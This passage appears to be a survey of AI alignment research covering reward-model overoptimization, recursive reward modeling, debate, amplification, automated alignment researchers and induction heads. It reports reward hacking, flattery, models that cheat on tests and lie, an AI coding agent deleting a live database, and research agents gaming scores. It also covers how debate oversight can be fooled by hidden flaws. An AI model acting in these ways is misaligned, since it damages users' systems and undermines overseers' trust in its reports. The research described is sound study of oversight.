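| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Feedback on situations that haven't happened yet; planning ahead; hard limits on actions |
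| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent doesn't learn the right behaviour | Training on difficult cases; uncertainty estimates; models built to generalise better |

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had found evidence of the problem in an Atari experiment that same year. When they trained a new agent against a finished, frozen reward model, the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

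Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and checked how the gold model scored them.

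They measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new answers, of log(π/ρ), the quantity in the 2019 penalty. They tried two ways of optimising. Best-of-*n* sampling writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The gold scores followed these curves:

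best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

R is the improvement over the original model, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation damages it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers, the improvement is back to zero, so the chosen answer is no better than a single attempt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

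Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better. Penalizing movement away from the original model helped less than the earlier work on summaries might suggest. The penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better answers at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

The same experiments give quantitative evidence of two other challenges, the amount of feedback and its distribution. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing, whatever the model's size. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. Gao and colleagues think that quality fell mainly because the answers drifted away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward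 model would keep favouring length after it had stopped helping. They also calculated that fresh feedback should raise quality in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. They didn't test this, but it agrees with the 2017 team's experience in Pong.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Researchers were still refining these curves in September 2026, when *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* noted that the 2022 work had found no clear law for the amount of preference data.

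The evidence for the last two challenges is less systematic. In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database. That was an unacceptable outcome, but one incident doesn't show how common such outcomes are. The reward-result gap had already appeared in 2017, when an agent trained on the real score in Enduro did worse than one trained on human feedback. Goal misgeneralization is a more worrying form of this gap, in which an agent trained on a correct reward pursues a different goal in a new situation.

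Learning from existing data may have been the most important of the remedies. Leike and colleagues suggested pretraining agents on such data, and guessed that an agent that already understood ideas such as fairness might need much less feedback. They also considered paying people to annotate every feature-length film on the Internet Movie Database, which would cost about $50 million. Language models pretrained on text later supplied much of that knowledge without the annotations.

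### A plan, its largest weakness and a judge

Some work is too long or too technical for the user to judge. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, the user would have to read every novel it produced. In *recursive reward modeling*, the user first trains simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar or assess how the characters develop. These agents then help the user judge the novels, and the novel-writing agent might later help judge harder work. Each helper also learns by reward modeling, on a task the user can judge, perhaps with help from still simpler agents.

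*New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the paper on LessWrong, and Leike gave a shorter example in the comments. One agent proposes a plan, and a second agent names the plan's largest weakness. A person decides whether it is a weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan. The first agent wins if the plan is accepted, and the second wins if it is rejected.

The planner is trying to make ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*) true, meaning that there is a plan *x* the person still accepts whatever weakness *y* the critic could name. Without a critic, the planner only needs a plan the person accepts, and the person has to find any flaws alone. More agents would add more layers of "there exists" and "for all", which in complexity theory let a judge with limited time settle much harder questions.

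Christiano called this analogy loose, because training doesn't produce the best possible plan or the best possible objection. If the critic misses the worst weakness, the person may approve a bad plan with more confidence than before. Leike and colleagues also left open whether one agent's mistakes would grow as it helped to train the next. And if the helpers overlook some aspect of a task, nothing constrains how the new agent handles it.

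One commenter didn't see how this resembled splitting the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums. Leike replied that it doesn't, because recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation of the plan, and the planner can produce the plan by any method.

### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI safety, asked in the same discussion whether the agenda was just part of Christiano's. Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was glad that more people would work on the idea, but disappointed that DeepMind apparently had no independent approach.

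Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure. When his group developed the idea, they had understood Christiano's *iterated amplification* as something quite different, closer to imitating an expert's reasoning step by step. Christiano replied that amplification was a very general framework that alternates between making an agent more capable, for example by letting it call on copies of itself, and training an efficient new agent to match the result. He said recursive reward modeling fits this framework, but he understood that DeepMind had reached it mostly independently. He also thought people would probably train AI systems in this general way even if they never read his work. If so, people would likely have reached the idea without either group's proposal, though either proposal could still have sped up the experiments.

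Dai's other objection was that human judges aren't safe either, because their judgment is reliable only in fairly familiar situations, and a very capable AI system could change a user's surroundings until that judgment no longer made sense. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the agenda, which dealt with aligning one agent with one user, in his view the hardest technical part.

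Dai didn't accept that division. He imagined a user whose preferences are sensible in a narrow range of situations and random elsewhere. An agent that pushes the world outside that range and then faithfully maximises the random preferences is hard to call aligned with the user. He suggested that DeepMind present its work as practice on an easier problem and say clearly what would remain unsolved.

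Dai was largely right. A research plan can reasonably set some problems aside, but this one affects what counts as success. Users' own ratings had helped reward the flattery ChatGPT showed in April 2025, which was a mild example of the problem. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their curves leave out any difference between what labelers choose and what people really want.

### Critics written by models

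Leike worked on human feedback and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He then took part in the two best-known tests of the critic idea.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Labelers who saw eight of these critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. To check whether labelers were just accepting false criticism, the researchers had writers plant a flaw in some summaries and record it. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged a similar share of the reported flaws to be valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without.

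Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise. But in the summary task, models could often tell that an answer was poor without naming the flaw, and the gap between these two abilities didn't shrink as models grew. A critic that leaves known flaws unnamed can't make the "for all" in Leike's formula true. Saunders and colleagues also questioned the assumption that judging is easier than doing. For example, to judge a plan for climate change, a person may need answers to economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Summaries were a fairly easy test, since labelers could judge one in about ten minutes.

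Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on a harder task, finding bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF. The helper itself therefore learned by reward modeling, as the 2018 agenda had proposed, whereas the 2022 critics had only imitated human examples.

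On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the model alone and made fewer false claims than it did.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers, though picking them out is also useful.

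Neither group carried out the step that would make the method recursive, which is to train a new agent on the assisted judgments and see whether it behaves better. McAleese and colleagues called this comparison too expensive and assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better models. They warned that critics could introduce consistent errors of their own, which a model might learn to exploit in training. They described critique as "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and didn't know whether it could support the later ones. Some 2021 work on summarisation had come closer to the full method, since Saunders and colleagues describe it as a variant.

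By 2026 developers widely used language models to judge other models. These often replaced the human judge, whereas the agenda was meant to make that judge more reliable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defence of that work, Christiano still thought recursive reward modeling and debate were plausible for systems slightly more capable than people. Leike said in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that proposals for scalable oversight were still only ideas and that "we don't really know how well they work".

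Leike has become more optimistic about alignment as a whole. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had cheated on tests and lied. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Neither assessment is direct evidence for recursive reward modeling, because a model can improve on these measures without a chain of agents helping people judge its work.

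## Debate, amplification and other proposals that needed more capable models

While DeepMind was planning agents that help people judge other agents, OpenAI published two similar proposals. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants. The language models of 2018 were too weak to test either idea properly.

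A sound method can fail when the model using it is too weak. Suppose a method breaks a task into 20 steps, and the result is right only if every step is. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task correctly about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Anyone who tried the method on the first model might well have dropped it. The method could even have made the results worse. If the model could answer 40% of such questions directly, splitting them into steps would lower its accuracy until it got about 95.5% of the steps right.

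Real errors aren't independent, and later steps sometimes catch earlier mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration. But an unsound method would also fail on the weak model, so the failed test doesn't show whether the method is sound.

### Two debaters and a few pixels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent said the most useful true things, and each agent is trained to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which, if true, makes honesty the best strategy.

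"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument until it reaches a claim they can settle, so they don't have to weigh every reason for every destination. A debater who abandons the line, say by switching to Hawaii, loses.

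In theory, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. Each extra round adds a "there exists" or "for all" to the formula behind Leike's example of a planner and a critic. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds, perfect play settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to about a trillion. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. The theorem assumes flawless debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy.

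"AI Safety via Debate" proposed debates in ordinary language, but dialogue systems were still far too weak, so the paper tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels of the digit's strokes, and 48.2% of the time from four. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit, a liar named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine possible lies worked.

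Much of this advantage came from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could win by getting the judge to name any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The experiment showed that a weak judge can do better when opponents choose the evidence. It couldn't show much about arguments, because the players could hide pixels but couldn't lie about them. They also found their moves by searching through thousands of continuations with full access to the judge. Their only advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture, which is a poor substitute for better reasoning. Irving and colleagues also had people debate photographs of cats and dogs and found lying extremely difficult, but the trial was informal. They worried that human judges might just stick to their existing beliefs, and suggested a majority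 vote among several judges as one remedy. Researchers hardly tested this until 2026.

### Splitting questions into smaller ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. Snap judgments about the designs may be poor, and it would take ten years to see how each one turned out. But a person can ask several copies of an AI assistant about costs, risks and the needs of different passengers, and then combine the answers. If the person and the copies together do even slightly better than one copy alone, the assistant can improve by learning to imitate the team's answers. The improved assistant then makes the team better, and the process repeats.

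"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) tested amplification on five toy tasks. One gave the model a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would end up after many repetitions. To find its position after 40 shuffles, amplification asks the model where 20 shuffles take the item, then where 20 more take it from there. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn these tasks. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions up, with modestly more training steps and about twice the computing per question.

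That procedure was a short program standing in for the person. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments therefore gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real problems. A computer could also check the answers to all five tasks, although the method is meant for tasks where nobody has such a check. Even on these tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depended on several smaller answers all being right.

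A separate objection was that the team might not inherit the person's good intentions. In an exchange that MIRI published, a critic of Christiano's proposal compared the team to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. The room as a whole might order food in Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use it to get the dish they like. A large team of assistants might likewise understand things that no member does, and nobody in it could then steer how the team used that understanding. Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts automatically make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment has specific causes in how people optimise a system, so the task was to avoid them. The toy tasks couldn't settle this either, since they involved no intentions that could go wrong.

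### Wrong by a factor of a hundred

Christiano had hoped to build a first amplification system with language models around the end of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude".

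He also concluded from this that researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited small ones. He considered this the most compelling argument against the impact of his own work.

His admission is a recollection in a comment thread, and "interesting" is subjective. But he helped invent both methods and had little reason to exaggerate how wrong he had been. Early readers were unlikely to have forecast model progress better than he did.

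### Whole books and written principles

Larger models first made decomposition work on a real task in 2021, when Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People could judge each step quickly without reading the whole novel, because the model had condensed the earlier parts. This was much closer to the 2018 proposals than the toy tasks were, since people supplied the judgments and no program could check the answers.

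The summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Splitting a novel into sections can lose details that only become important later. If a letter goes missing in chapter 2, the first summary may leave it out as trivial, and the model then can't connect it to chapter 30, where it resolves the plot. Summarizing each section more accurately wouldn't fully fix this, because the problem comes partly from how the method divides the task.

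Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a capable model as a supervisor more directly. Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in light of them. It then trained the model further, using the model's judgments of which of two answers followed the principles better. This produced a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harmful content, though the training still relied on people's judgments of helpfulness. One aim was to find simple ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems.

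The method depends on a model that can recognise a harmful answer, which a much weaker model could not have done reliably. It also lacks debate's main safeguard, an opponent with an incentive to point out where the supervising model went wrong, so people still have to find that model's consistent mistakes themselves.

### Debates in ordinary language

Debate took longer to show results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about long texts. Later experiments got better results with a setup like the digit game's, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in this setup,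 and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate both with and without a text hidden from the judge. Without one, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This case is more important for alignment, because the worry is about systems that reason better than people, who may have all the same documents.

Judges in these studies did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can bring that evidence back. But consultancy is a low standard for debate to beat, because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

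Carro and colleagues then ran their own test with 507 people and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever flown commercially. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

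| Who judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for human judges was statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above guessing between two options. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was far from significant. The weighted vote supports the 2018 suggestion of using several judges, at least for people. No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy.

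The weak results for AI judges matter because developers would like to use debate in training, which would involve millions of debates, too many for people to judge. According to Carro and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge has improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

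### Arguments that nobody can refute

In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out a problem with debate that more capable models don't obviously solve. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a hidden flaw that the opponent can't find in any reasonable time, and a more capable dishonest debater is also better at hiding flaws. The 2018 theorem had avoided this problem by assuming unlimited computing power.

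*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of the problem by making debaters avoid fragile arguments. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it, and she counts 66 in favour. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers support it, so she has wrongly counted at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she had counted only 50 in favour, one error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. In that case, the rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is fragile.

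The debate then continues with the claim that Bob picked. If Bob's chance is at least 1/ρ at each of *d* levels, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches it in at least one debate in 64, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance. Checking every claim three levels down would mean examining nearly a million (99³).

A chain of 20 steps that a single error can ruin is fragile in this way, since Bob has only a one in 20 chance of picking the bad step. Li and colleagues proved that no set of rules can do substantially better if it assumes nothing about how people reach their answers. So better models may not be enough for problems that people can only split into fragile pieces, and researchers would need a different kind of method.

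Two other theoretical papers question what a successful debate would establish. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to theories of debate, because a model may not be able to learn to find an answer that a judge could certify. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who make only accurate statements can still influence the judge by how they frame the evidence, even when the verdict is correct.

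### AI systems as alignment researchers

In August 2022 OpenAI published a plan that extended the idea of AI assistance. The company would train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. One worry is that people would have to trust these models' research before they had solved alignment. OpenAI's answer was that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, which DeepMind's 2018 agenda had also assumed.

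By 2026 models were good enough to try the last stage. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In April, Anthropic announced agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, these agents outperformed human researchers.

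The broadest test came in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and shared their results.

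Each method was scored mainly by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a model started at 0.4 and reached 0.7, the method had closed half the gap. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. For all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

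The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

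"Mitigated" also means reduced, and the fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but in the full results, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check for lost capability because it used too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the ten reported methods was flagged.

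In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Such audits are an imperfect measure. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its pre-release audits had shown no sign of such severe misalignment.

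The August study also avoided the problem that debate and amplification were supposed to solve, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure. The agents' success therefore didn't depend on a person judging their research. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, where an agent's mistakes could get past the people checking it. OpenAI's plan requires a way to supervise that kind of research, and the methods for doing so remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, though this depends somewhat on what counts as one. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises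 the criticism. But proofs are a favourable case because a critic can point to a specific step that doesn't follow.

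## Circuits and induction heads: the start of mechanistic interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, which might eventually let people check why a system gave an answer. Human feedback, debate and amplification instead train a system on judgments of its outputs. Much of the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability comes from a series of articles in the online journal Distill, starting in March 2020, that studied an image classifier. Two Anthropic papers, from December 2021 and March 2022, adapted the approach to language models.

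### Three claims about image networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims that they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a network. Each one is a direction in a layer's activations, and often just a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into *circuits*, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, which they called *universality*.

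"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that it is useful to state strong claims even at the risk of being wrong. It follows the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, and the third was badly mistaken.

Even the claim about features was controversial. Many researchers assumed that neurons have meanings, while others thought networks mostly detect textures or patterns people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues had shown a year earlier that a network can classify many images correctly from such hidden patterns.

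The test case was InceptionV1, a classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Distill invited researchers to go through it neuron by neuron and publish short articles on what they found.

### How a network detects a curve

One fairly early layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that detect curved edges, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. They get most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

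A neuron that responds to an arch is connected to a cruder detector for the same arch by a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. The large positive weights themselves form an arch, so the neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve with the right orientation at each point along it. The weights from crude detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the arch, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the total.

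Suppose five positions lie on the arch, with a weight of 1 for matching pieces and −1 for opposing ones. A full arch gives 5, and a single matching piece gives 1. A curve that bends the other way gives −5, which the neuron turns into zero.

Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence for this account. When they adjusted an image to activate a curve neuron as strongly as possible, they reliably got a curve. The photographs that activated the neuron most contained curves in the expected orientation. The neuron also responded to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As they rotated a picture, one curve neuron's response faded and the next one's grew. They could read a method for detecting curves off the weights, and neurons for circles and spirals in later layers used the curve neurons as expected. Finally, they set all the weights of a small network by hand,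 and its neurons behaved much like the learned ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes that reconstruction in more detail. The reconstruction is probably the most convincing of the seven, because someone who had misunderstood the circuit would be unlikely to build a working copy.

A separate article, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), was meant to persuade sceptics. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the neurons. Images that activated it strongly were nearly always curves. But strong activations are very rare, and across the whole dataset, most images he would have called curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. When they weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's output, clear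 and imperfect curves made up 55%. "Curve detector" therefore describes the neuron's strong responses well but its weak responses less completely. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also change the activation a lot, a small-scale version of the weakness behind adversarial examples.

Many neurons, though, have several unrelated meanings. In a later layer, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an arrangement Olah and colleagues called *superposition*. This makes circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes neurons with multiple meanings as a roadblock for the original project, and returns to the network with sparse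 autoencoders, a later tool for separating mixed features.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

Transformers needed a different analysis because they have attention layers, and InceptionV1 has nothing like them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with models of at most two layers and left out the *MLP layers*, the ordinary layers of neurons that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

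An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream. A head computes a *query* vector q for the current position and a *key* vector k for each position up to and including it. Then it calculates:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W *x*_j

Here *x*_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. The same exponential formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities turns the scores into these shares. The grid of weights W determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues showed that researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

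In a one-layer model, a key depends only on the token at its own position (and perhaps on the position itself). Such a model can learn that "keep", followed later by "in", makes "mind" more likely. But if the same head also learns "keep … at bay", it has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too.

With two layers, models learned something more general. Suppose the text so far is "Olga Brandt saw that Olga", with each word as one token. A head in the first layer, the *previous-token head*, attends to the token just before each position and adds a record of it to the residual stream:

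| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Olga | None |
| 2 | Brandt | Previous token was "Olga" |
| 3 | saw | Previous token was "Brandt" |
| 4 | that | Previous token was "saw" |
| 5 | Olga | Previous token was "that" |

The second layer contains an *induction head*. At position 5, its query represents the current token, "Olga", and its keys come from the records in the last column, so only position 2 matches. If the match scores 6 and the other four positions score 0, position 2 gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or about 99%, of the attention. The head then copies the token at position 2, "Brandt", and raises its score as the next token. Adding 4 to that score would raise a probability of 1% to about 36%.

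If a head matched "Olga" against the tokens themselves, it would attend to position 1 and copy "Olga" again. The previous-token head shifts the match forward by one position, so the algorithm needs two layers.

For any tokens A and B, an induction head makes B more likely after A B … A. To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens and repeated it three times. The heads still attended to the right places, though the model could not have learned from its training data which random token follows which.

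### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve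 had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the jump nor the heads.

The models' predictions also changed in two ways that an induction head would cause. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

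To test whether induction heads caused the jump, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could mix each position's key with the key of the position before. A single layer could then form an induction head, which normally takes two. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and deeper ones showed it earlier than they did without the change. The researchers also removed heads one at a time in small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

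They didn't have these removal experiments for their large models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

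Even the "medium" rating in the bottom right cell may be too high. The large models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous when they weren't. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

The researchers' best evidence that the heads did more than copy came from a few examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. One induction head attended to the matching words of a sentence in another language. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These heads show that the mechanism can handle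 looser matches, but they don't show how much large models rely on it.

After the jump, a two-layer model scored about the same on this measure as the 13-billion-weight model. Large models predict text much better, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. So the measure misses much of what had impressed people about GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

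### Publication outside the usual venues

Distill described the Circuits series as "early stage exploratory research". Earlier contributors to the series decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Distill paused publication in 2021, and Anthropic published the two transformer papers on its own website. None of this work needed approval from conference reviewers like those who had found learning from human preferences incremental. Olah and colleagues mentioned a worry among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative to be science, and replied that the discovery of cells had been a qualitative result too.

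Early readers were mostly encouraging. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in a forum post also titled *Zoom In*, praised the article for making concrete, testable claims that people might build a field on. A newsletter item, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, credited it with substantive evidence for its claims about features and circuits, but not for universality. One forum commenter, who hadn't yet read the article, expected very deep networks to change their data gradually, in a way that looks nothing like steps a person could follow.

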